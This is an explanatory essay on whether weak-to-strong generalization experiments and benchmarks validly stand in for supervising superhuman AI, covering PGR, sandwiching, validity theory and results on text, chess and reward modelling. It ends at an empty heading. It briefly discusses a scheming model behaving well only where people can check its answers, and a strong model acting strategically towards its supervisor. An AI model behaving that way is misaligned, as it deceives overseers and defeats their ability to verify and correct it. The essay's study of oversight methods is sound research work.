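# Are Classification Benchmarks Valid Stand-ins for Supervising Superhuman AI Systems?

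## How experiments stand in for supervising systems more capable than people

AI safety researchers study how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In most of their experiments, a small AI model stands in for the person and a larger one stands in for the advanced system. Both work on short questions with known answers, such as whether a film review is positive or negative.

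The problem comes from the way developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. In finetuning, developers train it further on a smaller set of examples so that it does what they want. Much of finetuning relies on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare the model's replies, and training makes the kind they rate well more likely. RLHF works very well as long as people can tell a good reply from a bad one.

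*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a 2023 OpenAI paper by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, gives the example of a superhuman assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No human reviewer could reliably tell whether the code does what the user intended, whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly, or whether the code is safe to run. Reviewers could still rate the code, but their ratings would reflect how it looks to someone who does not understand it, and training would push the assistant towards whatever earns high ratings. Developers could instead train an automated safety checker on code that people can judge, then use it on the million lines. Nobody knows how such a checker would behave on code that its human teachers could not assess.

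### Small models in place of people

A direct test would put people in charge of a system that surpasses them and observe what happens. When Burns and colleagues wrote, no system surpassed people across the board, so they could not run this test. Having such a system would not have been enough, because if no person can tell whether a million lines of code are safe, no experimenter can tell whether the supervision succeeded. According to Burns and colleagues, earlier research had mostly avoided this difficulty by either studying superhuman systems through theory and toy problems or studying real people supervising real models that the people could still judge.

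OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the company's announcement of the paper, describes people as "weak supervisors" relative to superhuman models. Because the gap in ability is what matters, researchers can reproduce it with two less capable parties. A small model takes the place of the person, and a larger model takes the place of the superhuman system. The researchers themselves have the correct answers.

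The set-up is practical because it works with any pair of models in which one is weaker than the other, and with any task that has a dataset and a way of scoring. It needs no human participants, so researchers can test ideas quickly. Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much compute to pretrain as the smallest.

In weak-to-strong generalization, a student model does better than the weaker supervisor that labelled its training data. Suppose a small model labels any film review full of praise as positive, so it gets the sarcastic ones wrong. A larger model trained on those labels might learn to make the same errors, because the training rewards it for matching the labels. But if the larger model learned to recognise sarcasm in pretraining, it may instead learn a simpler rule, that a positive label means the reviewer liked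 the film, and label the sarcastic reviews correctly.

The method is therefore meant to elicit knowledge and ability that the model already has. On this view, the supervisor only has to show the model which task is wanted, not teach it how to do the task. Burns and colleagues argue that a model able to write complicated code should "intuitively also know" whether the code follows the user's instructions. The method depends heavily on this assumption, because a supervisor cannot elicit knowledge that the model lacks.

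### Tasks with an answer key

Most of these experiments use classification tasks, in which the answer is one of a few fixed labels, such as true or false. Burns and colleagues converted 22 public datasets, covering ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and other subjects, into choices between two labels. The two labels are about equally common in each dataset, so random guessing is right about 50% of the time.

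In a generation task, the model composes its own output, such as an essay, a program or a piece of advice. The paper has one generation task, chess puzzles, where the model has to produce a move instead of picking one from a list. This is a very constrained case of generation, since the researchers score only the first move and each puzzle comes with a best move.

Burns and colleagues' remaining task concerns reward models. A company training a chatbot by RLHF collects a limited set of comparisons, in which people read several replies to the same request and say which they prefer. It then trains a separate model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. The chatbot trains against the reward model's scores, so people don't have to rate every reply. A reward model's job is close to classification, since it predicts which of two replies a person preferred. They studied only this job,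 with the reward model's accuracy as the goal, and left out the later step in which a chatbot learns to score highly on it.

Ground truth means the labels that an experiment treats as correct when scoring. For a chess puzzle, it is the best move in the position. For a reward model, it is a human rater's recorded preference, which is wrong if the rater picked the worse reply.

### Three training runs and one number

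The experiment itself consists of three training runs on the same task.

1. **The weak supervisor.** Researchers finetune a small pretrained model on ground truth labels. The small model then labels a fresh batch of examples that were not part of its training, and gets some of them wrong.
2. **The strong student.** They finetune a large model on the small model's labels, mistakes included. Ground truth plays no part in this run.
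3. **The strong ceiling.** They finetune the same large model, starting again from its pretrained state, on ground truth labels. Its score stands for the best that the large model can do on the task, or, as Burns and colleagues gloss it, "everything the strong model knows".

Finally, the researchers score all three models against ground truth on test examples. They need the ceiling to interpret the student's score, because a student that gets 75% of the answers right may have reached the limit of its ability or may know far more than the weak labels drew out.

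Burns and colleagues condense the three scores into one number, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60%, the strong ceiling 90% and the strong student 75%. The gap between supervisor and ceiling is 30 points and the student has closed 15 of them, so the PGR is 15/30 = 0.5. A student that scored 60% would have a PGR of 0, and one that scored 90% would have a PGR of 1. A student that scored 54%, below its supervisor, would have a PGR of −0.2.

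PGR is a share of a gap, so it does not show how wide the gap was. Scores of 88%, 89% and 90% for supervisor, student and ceiling also yield a PGR of 0.5, although the student has gained only one point. With a gap this narrow, an error of half a point in measuring the student's score changes the PGR by 0.25. PGR also does not measure reliability. In the first example, the student recovers half the gap but still gets one answer in four wrong, compared with one in ten at the ceiling.

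The experiments use ground-truth labels to train the weak supervisor and the ceiling model, and to score all three models. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that there will be no ground truth for tasks that superhuman models solve and people cannot evaluate, but they allow themselves to use it now for scientific purposes. They also consulted it many times while developing their methods, which risks tuning the methods to the test. To limit that risk, they held out their largest model and about half of the language datasets throughout the project. They say the set-up removes one of the main mismatches between earlier experiments and the real problem, and they list others that remain.

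### Helping the judge

A second family of experiments studies scalable oversight, meaning methods that improve the supervisor's judgement, often with AI help, so that the supervisor can handle a more capable system. A model might point out flaws in another model's output, or break a long problem into pieces small enough for a person to check. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. These methods usually rely on some feature of the problem, most often that recognising a good answer takes less skill than producing one. Jan Leike, a co-author of the OpenAI paper, gives an example in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. He would probably not have come up with the weak-to-strong approach, but once Collin Burns proposed it, the team quickly saw that it was worth pursuing.

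Researchers test scalable oversight with a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The model's knowledge of a subject falls between that of two groups of people. Non-experts, who know less than the model, supervise it using the tools and procedures being tested, and experts, who know more, score the result. For example, people who cannot program might try to train a model to write short functions, and the researchers would then compare it with a model that software engineers had trained. Or people who barely know French might supervise a translation from it with only a dictionary. The experts' knowledge must stay out of the supervision because it serves as the answer key. The tools and procedures have worked if the non-experts reach the same verdicts as the experts. The design requires people who know more than the model, so once the model surpasses the best human experts,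 nobody is left to score the result.

Ansh, a researcher writing on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, points out that a weaker language model can also fill the non-expert's role. The experiment then looks much like the weak-to-strong one, with a weak model supervising a strong one and an answer key held back for scoring. But scalable oversight tries to improve the labels themselves. In the code review example, it would give the reviewer an assistant that finds and explains bugs, in the hope that the reviewer's verdicts become accurate enough to train on in the ordinary way. A weak-to-strong method would instead train the student on the verdicts, mistakes included, and rely on it to generalize beyond them to what the reviewer intended.

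Ansh sees the two as independent approaches to one problem and wants researchers to mix them freely, or at least compare them. Leike also expects to use both. In one of Leike's schemes, people with AI assistance compare pairs of replies, and a strong model learns from those comparisons by a weak-to-strong method and becomes the reward model. But the two approaches carry different risks. Using a weak-to-strong method where nobody can check the answers involves what Leike calls a "leap of faith", which Leike dislikes taking.

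In practice, the experiments have also differed in the size of the ability gap between the supervisor and the model it supervises. A judge can benefit from critiques or arguments only if it can follow them, and Ansh observed soon after the OpenAI paper that models had only just become competent enough to do so. The paper's weakest supervisors, comparable to the early language model GPT-2, were far below that level. Weak-to-strong experiments could therefore test a very large gap, while experiments with an assisted model as judge were limited to a modest one.

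### More capable at what?

"Superhuman" is only well defined for a specific domain. Leike notes that GPT-4 would beat any human at a trivia quiz but lose to most educated people at arithmetic. Newer models have different strengths, but their abilities are still uneven.

In medical diagnosis, AI already does better than most practitioners. Reuters reported in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) that Microsoft researchers gave their system more than 300 highly unusual and confusing cases, and it was more than twice as accurate as general physicians. This leaves open how a specialist in the relevant disease would have done. Nori, Daswani and colleagues, in *SDBench*, describe a test much richer than a choice between two labels. The system receives a brief summary that does not reveal the diagnosis, asks questions, orders tests and then commits to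 a diagnosis. A judge compares that diagnosis with the ground truth on a scale from 1 to 5 and counts a 4 or a 5 as correct. The researchers can establish that the system outdoes most doctors without outdoing those doctors themselves, because the cases come from clinical reports that already record the diagnosis.

Other work has no such record. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had models design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same report attributes the gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which developers can readily apply there because a computer can check the solutions. AI has tended to pull ahead first in domains where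 a person or a machine can check the answers.

The experiments need an answer key, which complicates the argument experimenters want to make, because people will most need help with supervision where no key exists. A method may do well on film reviews, chess puzzles and recorded preferences, and its inventors may hope it would do as well on a million lines of code. This leaves open what success on tasks with known answers can show about supervising a system whose answers nobody can check.

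## What would make a stand-in task valid

A test is valid only for a particular use. A spelling test may measure spelling well but intelligence badly, and an experiment on film reviews may settle one question about supervising superhuman systems but not a harder one. Psychologists developed much of the vocabulary for this problem in the 1950s, when they too wanted to measure things that nobody could observe directly.

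### Three kinds of validity

Construct validity is whether a test measures what its users claim it measures. A construct is an attribute, such as anxiety, that people have to infer from behaviour. The classic account is Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed a psychology exam. Anyone can use that correlation to predict sweating without deciding what the test measures. But a researcher who claims that it measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because it might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might sweat more over a failed exam. If the researcher is right, scores should also rise with other signs of anxiety, such as how tense the students seem to their friends, and should be unrelated to signs of ambition,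 such as career aims.

In weak supervision, the score is usually the performance gap recovered (PGR), and the construct is how well the training elicits the student's knowledge. A PGR of 0.5 could have other explanations. The student might have been trained on the test questions in pretraining and memorized the answers. Or the small model's mistakes might be random, so that almost any student could average them out. Researchers can check for this by training another student on labels with the same number of mistakes, placed at random. If that student does much better, the small model's mistakes have a pattern that is harder to overcome, and averaging out noise cannot fully explain the PGR.

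A result has external validity if it holds outside the setting where researchers found it. A training method might recover 80% of the gap on film reviews but only 10% on legal contracts, or it might work when a small model supplies the labels but fail when people do. The original measurement would still be sound, but only for film reviews or for labels from small models.

A score has predictive validity if it forecasts a later outcome. Cronbach and Meehl mention an employer who tests how well workers manipulate blocks only because the result may predict something the employer cares about. In weak supervision, researchers could rank ten training methods by PGR now and rank them again when the next generation of models arrives. If the best methods stay near the top, PGR has some predictive validity. Researchers can repeat this check with each generation only while someone can still score the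 strong model's answers, so it cannot test the most important forecast, which is how well the methods will work after that.

Cronbach and Meehl use "criterion" to mean the outcome that a test should predict, and argue that researchers must investigate construct validity whenever no criterion is fully adequate. Sometimes the criterion is no better than the test. In one of their examples, a psychiatrist rates an easy-going patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. Reward-model experiments have a similar weakness, because a student model that recognises the better reply is marked wrong whenever the rater picked the worse one.

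A measure can also become more trustworthy than the criterion first used to validate it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with what felt hot. Thermometers then proved more consistent than touch, and physicists developed a theory of heat that explained why they worked, so people no longer check them against touch. Measures of oversight might one day deserve more trust than the human judgements first used to validate them, but they would need a comparable theory explaining why they work.

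### What recent studies of benchmarks found

AI researchers have often skipped this kind of work. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles presented evidence that the benchmark had construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Most benchmarks (81.3%) scored answers at least partly by exact matching against an answer key, and 40.7% used no other scoring method.

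Many benchmarks reuse questions written for another purpose. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. Its numbers are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score would not predict how it handles larger ones. Weak-to-strong experiments reuse whole datasets in this way. The people who compiled film-review datasets wanted to test sentiment classification and had no reason to choose examples that resemble the cases humans will be unable to judge.

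The review did not assess weak supervision experiments, and a benchmark may be valid even if its creators never argued that it was. But Bean and colleagues draw a distinction about GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, that applies here too. They consider it generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics but are more cautious about treating its scores as evidence of logical reasoning. The step from labelling film reviews to supervising superhuman systems is much larger than the step from grade-school mathematics to logical reasoning.

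One statistical check is to compare scores across tests. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), scores on several tests of mathematical reasoning should largely agree (convergent validity), and the pattern of agreement should distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity). If PGR measured a general quality of a training method, a method that did well on text classification should also do well on chess and reward modelling. Burns and colleagues found that none of their methods worked consistently in all three. A high PGR is therefore evidence about how well a method works on a particular kind of task.

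Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, studied AI judges, which are models that grade other models' output, and the label sets that researchers use to check them. They fitted simple predictors to part of each of five public label sets and tested them on the rest. The predictors had no access to the quality being judged and read only surface features, such as length, punctuation and formatting. Chen and colleagues report that, given two replies to the same prompt, the predictors picked the one that the label set preferred 55% to 67% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the predictors beat chance by only 5 to 17 percentage points.

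The predictors were right on 54.7% of pairs in RM-Bench, 62.4% in both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and 67.4% in MT-Bench, whose labels are human votes. The range comes from these four sets. The fifth, HelpSteer2, has ratings of single replies instead of pairs, and the predictors did little better than chance on it.

These figures show that surface features carry some information about the labels, but not that the labels are wrong, since a better reply may also happen to be shorter or tidier. Chen and colleagues cannot tell whether the MT-Bench voters were largely voting for length. The predictors also do not seem to have learned one general pattern. Only two pairings of the sets allowed a predictor fitted on one set to be scored on the other, and in both it did much worse than on the set it was fitted on.

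Chen and colleagues conclude that high agreement with such labels is not evidence of valid evaluation, but this is too strong for the figures. Simple predictors that use only surface features can match a judge that agrees with 65% of the labels in MT-Bench. They can't match one that agrees with 90%, although a more sophisticated surface predictor might do better than these did. The conclusion does hold for another dataset that Chen and colleagues examined, in which the labels followed from how each text was produced and the predictors were right on 99.6% of pairs.

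A weak supervision experiment on preference labels could go wrong in the same way. Suppose that surface features alone predict 62% of the labels, the weak supervisor scores 58% and the student scores 62%. The PGR would be positive, but the student might only have become better at spotting the shorter reply. Precautions against one shortcut can also create another. RewardBench tries to stop models from succeeding by picking the longer reply, and as a result a rule that always picks the shorter one is right on 59.7% of pairs.

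Chen and colleagues also directly tested whether seven AI judges could tell when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. They made small edits to the claims, such as deleting a "may", and three human annotators decided which edits made a claim overreach. The judges kept their verdicts on 94.5% of the edits that should not have changed them, but changed their verdicts on only 31.9% of the edits that should have. A judge that always gave the same verdict would be perfectly consistent but useless, so consistency alone is a poor reason to trust a supervisor.

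### Four conclusions, from weakest to strongest

Researchers might want a stand-in task to show that something can happen, that one method beats another, that a method will reach a certain level of performance across a larger gap in ability than the one tested, or that a particular system is safely supervised. The later a conclusion comes in this list, the more closely the experiment needs to resemble the real situation.

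One clear case is enough to show that something can happen. Burns and colleagues found students that outdid their supervisors, and EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, found the same across 21 text datasets with openly available models. These results show that a student need not inherit all its supervisor's mistakes, however little the weak supervisor resembles a person. The experimenters only have to rule out rival explanations, such as remembered answers.

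An artificial task can still show which method is best, as long as it affects every method about equally. If testing on film reviews raises every method's score 20 points above what it would be in practice, the ranking stays the same. The comparison can mislead when the task helps one method more than another. Burns and colleagues suspect that many of their tasks appeared in some form in the models' pretraining data, and that this helps prompting, in which a model sees a few examples in its input and gets no further training, more than it helps finetuning. Prompting could then do better than finetuning in the experiment but worse in practice. Improvements can also be hard to reproduce, even in experiments. EleutherAI tried several changes to the training procedure, and only one, an added term that encourages confident answers, showed possible signs of helping consistently.

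To forecast how well a method will do, researchers need its score on the stand-in task to carry over, as well as its rank among other methods. They also need to know how performance changes as the gap between supervisor and model widens, which Burns and colleagues list as an open question. Suppose the PGR falls from roughly 0.8 to 0.7 to 0.6 as the gap grows tenfold at each step. After four more steps, a straight line would put it at 0.2, while a curve that levels off might keep it near 0.5. With some measurement error, the data would fit either.

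In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike guesses that the superhuman models his team was aiming at would be less than 10,000 times beyond human-level models in effective pretraining compute, though he calls compute an imperfect proxy for ability. The OpenAI experiments span a far larger gap in compute, but only with models whose answers people could check, unlike the superhuman models the forecast is about.

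The conclusion that a particular system is safely supervised has to hold for that system on its real tasks, and has to account for its rare failures. Average accuracy is a poor guide to those failures. A safety checker that catches 99% of harmful changes to a program gives little protection if the strong model can find the kind of change the checker misses. Burns and colleagues do not expect strong benchmark performance to justify enough trust for high-stakes use, and they want a thorough understanding of when and why the methods work.

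Ansh suggests that developers could run sandwiching experiments on the exact system they plan to deploy, using fields that resemble the ones that matter but where people can check the answers. For example, designing secure cryptography might stand in for AI safety research. Developers would then no longer have to generalize from one system to another, but they would still have to generalize from one field to another. Ansh points out that a scheming model could probably tell the two fields apart and behave well only where people can check its answers.

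### A model of the problem or a method for solving it

Researchers disagree about whether weak-to-strong generalization is a model of the problem of supervising superhuman systems or a method for solving it. Burns and colleagues presented their set-up as an analogy for people supervising such systems. On this view, researchers can use it to test any technique, including scalable oversight. Others treat it as a method. Leike discusses how to combine it with scalable oversight, and *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the field, lists it as an approach that uses weaker models to supervise stronger ones. Burns and colleagues also lean toward this second view when they note that it would be convenient to align GPT-4 with only GPT-3-level supervision.

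What an experiment has to establish depends on who will supply the labels. If a company plans to have a small model label data for a larger one, the experiment is a trial run, since the small model's mistakes are the ones the larger model will face. The company still needs the result to hold on its own tasks, but the small model doesn't need to err as people do. If people will supply the labels, as Leike eventually intends, someone has to argue that the small model resembles them. *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* objects that existing set-ups differ in important ways from the real goal of alignment. That objection is strongest when the small model is standing in for people.

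It is also unclear why a company would use a small model's labels. A company that trusts its strong model could have that model label the data, and would probably get better labels. Without that trust, the company has to worry about deception, which a small model's labels don't help rule out.

Much of the disagreement goes away once the phenomenon, the experimental set-up and the techniques have separate names. The phenomenon is a student model outperforming its supervisor. The set-up, in which a small model labels a large model's training data, is a way to test candidate techniques, such as a change to the training objective that strengthens the effect. A good result in this set-up shows that a technique works when the supervisor is a small model, but extending that result to human supervisors requires a further argument.

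### The argument from analogy

That further argument is an analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the basic form, in which one case resembles another in known respects and the first has some further feature, so the second plausibly has it too. Here the first case is a small model supervising a larger one, the second is a person supervising a superhuman system, and the further feature is that the method works.

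Arguments from analogy vary widely in strength. Engineers can predict the stresses in a planned structure by measuring water flowing through pipes, because the equations for the two have the same form. The philosopher Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that other planets might have inhabitants, since they too orbit the sun and turn on an axis. Counting similarities does not separate good analogies from bad ones. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, and Antarctica resembles Mars today more than it resembles the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago. Yet ancient Mars is more likely to have had life, because cold makes life less likely.

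The philosopher Mary Hesse held that in a good analogy, the known similarities are causally connected to the feature being inferred, and the two cases do not differ in anything essential to that connection. Physicists once modelled heat on the flow of a fluid. When they discovered that heat is not conserved, the analogy became unacceptable by Hesse's standard, because conservation is central to the theory of fluid flow. Paul Bartha, another philosopher, tied the test more closely to the conclusion at issue. In his version, one first explains why the feature holds in the known case, then checks whether the other case lacks anything the explanation depends on.

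Burns and colleagues explain weak-to-strong generalization by saying that the strong model already knows the task from pretraining, so the weak labels only have to indicate which task to do. The physical differences between people and small models don't affect this explanation. But it would matter a great deal if the strong model could easily predict a person's mistakes, because it would then match the labels better by copying the person than by answering correctly.

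This explanation is still tentative. Burns and colleagues do not know, for example, why their simplest method did better on text classification than on reward modelling. An analogy can be reasonable without a known causal link. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity and inferred that metal points would attract lightning too, although he knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction. Franklin wanted to test his inference by experiment, but researchers cannot do the same where no one can score a superhuman system's answers.

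The whole argument needs five premises:

1. **Weak models err as people would.** The student finds a small model's mistakes about as easy to copy as it would find a person's.
2. **The strong model's knowledge is as hard to elicit as superhuman knowledge would be.** Its success does not depend on having read people's answers to similar questions.
3. **Success at labelling carries over to training open-ended output.** A model that learns to pick the better of two replies can also guide the training of a system that writes essays, programs or plans.
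4. **The strong model does not act strategically towards its supervisor.** It does not, for instance, behave well only when it expects someone to check.
5. **The outcome can be checked.** Someone can find out whether the supervision worked, as experimenters do with an answer key.

Later sections present the results of the experiments and then test each of these premises. Burns and colleagues concede that the first two may fail in ways that make their results look better than they should. But a failure could also make the experiments understate how well students would do under human supervision, for example if people's mistakes proved harder to copy than a small model's.

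How much a false premise matters depends on the conclusion. The experiments directly show that a student can outdo its supervisor, so that claim doesn't require any of the five premises to hold for superhuman systems. A ranking of methods can still be correct when a premise is false if the error affects all the methods about equally. A forecast requires researchers to know the size of the error and correct for it. To show by this argument that a particular system is safely supervised, they would need all five premises to hold for that system.

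## What text classification, chess puzzles and reward modelling showed

Many later experiments borrow their tasks from Burns and colleagues, who ran the same procedure on text classification, chess puzzles and reward modelling. On text classification, the larger models trained on weak labels showed much of what they could do, and larger students made better use of the labels. On chess puzzles, larger students made worse use of them, and on reward modelling, students showed very little of what they could do.

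### What the supervisor has to know

The text tasks are yes-or-no questions. In one dataset, the model classifies proposed answers to science questions as right or wrong. In others, it classifies whether an excuse is valid, a sentence is grammatical or a tweet is positive. Depending on the dataset, the supervisor needs school science, common sense or ordinary moral judgement. The creators of the public datasets provided the labels, which they mostly collected from people.

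Many of these datasets began as multiple-choice tests. Burns and colleagues split each question into pairs of the question and one possible answer, and kept as many right answers as wrong ones. If one label still made up more than 55% of a dataset, they dropped examples at random until both labels were equally common. The supervisor therefore judges each answer without seeing the alternatives. It labels each pair with the probability that the answer is right, so a label of 0.7 means 70% confidence.

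The chess puzzles come from lichess.org. The model is given the moves that led to a position and generates the next one, which counts as correct only if it matches the first move of the recorded solution. Each puzzle is built to have a single good move, which a chess engine can check. Finding that move often requires looking several moves ahead. Each supervisor was trained on 50,000 puzzles and labelled another 50,000 for its student. The labels gave only the move the supervisor rated most likely, without its confidence. The models' pretraining data already included chess games between players rated 1800 or above, a strong amateur level, who did not always play the best move.

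For reward modelling, the model is given a conversation and two possible replies, and scores each reply separately. The difference between the scores gives the probability that the second reply is better. The labels are human raters' choices from the private data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, so outsiders cannot rerun this part of the study. A supervisor may need to know about anything users ask, from tax law to Python. It also has to know the raters' standards, which no engine or textbook can settle, such as whether they prefer a short, cautious answer to a full one.

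### What plain finetuning recovered

In the simplest version of the experiment, which Burns and colleagues call naive finetuning, the student trains directly on the weak labels. Students outperformed their supervisors on all three tasks, in almost every pairing of model sizes.

On text classification, the PGR was above 0.2 even when the student had many orders of magnitude more compute than its supervisor. It rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student, and was often above 0.5 for the largest students. In a 2024 talk, Burns and colleagues gave an example in which a GPT-2-level supervisor scored about 62% and GPT-4, trained on correct labels, scored about 90%. With those scores, a PGR of 0.5 would put the student at 76%.

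On chess puzzles, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size. For any given supervisor, it fell as the student grew. Burns and colleagues also tested models without finetuning, and some did better than the same models after training by a much weaker supervisor. PGR does not show this decline because it measures the student's gain over its supervisor, not over its own earlier performance. A student can therefore have a positive PGR and still play worse than it did before training.

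On reward modelling, the students usually recovered about a tenth of the gap. Even when student and supervisor were fairly close in compute, the PGR almost never exceeded 0.2. Burns and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. The reward-model result is their most direct evidence, although they did not train a chatbot against the reward model.

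### Methods that helped one task at a time

Burns and colleagues then tried to improve on plain finetuning. Their most successful method on text, an auxiliary confidence loss, lets the student overrule its supervisor. (A loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce.) It works in four steps:

1. The student gives its own probability of "yes" for each example in a batch.
2. The method turns these probabilities into firm answers. The half of the batch with the highest probabilities becomes "yes", or 1, and the other half becomes "no", or 0.
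3. It mixes each firm answer with the weak label to form a target: target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × firm answer.
4. Training moves the student's probability towards the target.

The weight α starts at zero, so the student at first learns only from its supervisor. α rises to 0.5 over the first fifth of training, or to 0.75 for the largest students.

Suppose the supervisor gives a sarcastic film review a 0.7 probability of being positive, while the student gives it 0.2 and its firm answer is 0. Plain finetuning would push the student towards 0.7. With α at 0.5, the target is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.35, which favours a negative label. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.175, lower than the student's own estimate, so training makes the student more confident that its supervisor is wrong. This helps if the student's first impression is right, but it reinforces the error if the student has misunderstood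 the task.

The confidence loss raised the median PGR on text from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. In the example from the talk, that would raise the score from 69% to 84%. The method did slightly worse than plain finetuning when the student was small, and Burns and colleagues said it gave negative results on two or three of the 22 datasets.

The second step relies on the datasets being balanced, since it turns half of the batch into "yes" because half of the correct answers are "yes". Under the same rule, a safety checker that sees one harmful change in every thousand would treat hundreds of harmless ones as harmful. For unbalanced data, Burns and colleagues recommend estimating the share of each label from the supervisor's predictions, but a weak supervisor may get those shares wrong too. They add that such balancing is practical only when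 there are few possible answers, which rules out most open-ended work. The balancing made little difference for most pairs of models, so it cannot account for the whole improvement, but it mattered a good deal in a few settings.

For chess, Burns and colleagues used bootstrapping, which crosses a large gap between supervisor and student in several small steps. The smallest model labels puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labels a fresh set for a still larger one. They ran three rounds, with two intermediate models between the first supervisor and the final student. The method suits chess because PGR there is high for small gaps and low for large ones. With bootstrapping, accuracy kept rising as the student grew, instead of levelling off as it did with plain finetuning.

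For reward modelling, the student received extra language-model training before it saw any weak labels. It learned to predict, word by word, the conversations and replies in the comparison data, without any record of which reply the rater had preferred. The aim was to make the relevant concepts more prominent in the model. The extra training raised the PGR by about 0.1 to 0.2, even though the ceiling model received the same training and improved too.

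That gain may be partly artificial. People or stronger models wrote some of the replies, so the student was trained on good answers that a weak supervisor could not have supplied. When Burns and colleagues also stopped training at the point of highest accuracy on the true labels, PGR reached 0.3 to 0.4, in the range of the other two tasks. Stopping at that point is impossible in practice without the true labels.

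| Task | Confidence loss | Bootstrapping | Extra language-model training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification | Large gain at wide gaps | Small gain | No result |
| Chess puzzles | No result | Large gain, mostly for large students | No result |
| Reward modelling | No gain | No gain | Gain of 0.1 to 0.2 |

Most of their other ideas failed. Training only on the labels the supervisor was most confident about helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but stopped helping at around 70% to 80%. Neither stronger regularization, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, nor averaging the model's weights over the course of training brought a significant improvement. They had not tuned these methods carefully, so the failures are weak evidence that the methods don't work.

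### Why the tasks disagree

If Burns and colleagues had tested only text classification, they could have reported that stronger students make better use of weak labels, which is encouraging for anyone who expects much stronger models. Chess puzzles alone would have suggested that stronger students make worse use of weak labels, and that bootstrapping is the remedy. Reward modelling alone would have suggested that weak labels elicit little and that neither remedy works. The models came from one family and the formula was the same throughout, so the conclusion depended on the choice of task. A forecast for superhuman systems needs both the level of PGR and its trend, and both differed between tasks.

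Reward modelling is also the closest of the three to what AI companies do. It uses the data behind a real product, and it gave the worst result. That result should count for more than the encouraging average over 22 public datasets, though reward modelling has the least trustworthy ground-truth labels of the three.

Differences in training complicate the comparison between tasks. The text students made two passes through their data and stopped early if their agreement with held-out weak labels began to fall. The chess students made five passes and the reward models made one, and neither used early stopping. The chess students also learned from single moves, while the others learned from probabilities. The stopping rule explains little of the difference in results, because stopping reward models at the ideal moment added only about 0.05 to their PGR.

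Burns and colleagues suspect that the answer is salience, meaning how readily available a concept already is inside the strong model. Praise and complaint are familiar concepts to a model trained on millions of reviews, but which of two ChatGPT replies a rater would prefer is a less natural category. In EleutherAI's version of the idea, the weak labels fit the supervisor's flawed rule better than they fit the truth, but the student's prior belief favours the truth. Extra language-model training on the comparison data helps, which fits this account. But nobody has measured salience independently of the results it is meant to explain, and Burns and colleagues list a good definition of it as an open question.

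Random inconsistency among raters doesn't explain the reward-model result, because random errors in the test labels make the measured PGR noisier without lowering it on average. Suppose the supervisor, student and ceiling would score 70%, 80% and 90% against perfect labels, for a PGR of 0.5. If a fifth of the test labels are flipped at random, the scores become 62%, 68% and 74%, and the PGR is still 0.5.

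If raters have a consistent quirk, such as favouring confident replies, the ceiling model can learn it from their choices and score higher on the test as a result. A student that judged the replies on their merits would lose points. Some of the missing 90% of the gap may therefore be raters' taste that the student did not learn from the weak labels. Nobody can tell how much without a better standard than the raters.

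Chess may be hard for the simpler reason that each puzzle has many possible answers. On a balanced yes/no task, any supervisor better than chance gets most labels right. A chess position often has dozens of legal moves, so a weak player may choose wrongly on most puzzles. Knowing that a move is wrong also reveals little about which move is right, whereas a wrong "no" means the answer is "yes". This would explain both the near-zero PGR with the smallest supervisors and the success of bootstrapping, in which the student's labels come from a better player. It can't explain the difficulty of reward modelling, which, like a yes/no task, has only two possible answers.

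*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that a student's improvement over its supervisor is at most proportional to the square root of a measure of their disagreement. Cutting the disagreement to a quarter would therefore halve the largest possible improvement. Disagreement is necessary for improvement but doesn't guarantee it, because a student can also disagree with its supervisor when the supervisor is right.

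*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) argues that the student inherits the mistakes it can easily express with the main features it has already learned. Reward modelling would then go badly if large models could easily represent small models' errors of preference, such as a liking for longer replies. This guess is testable, but the OpenAI experiments do not settle it.

### What later experiments found

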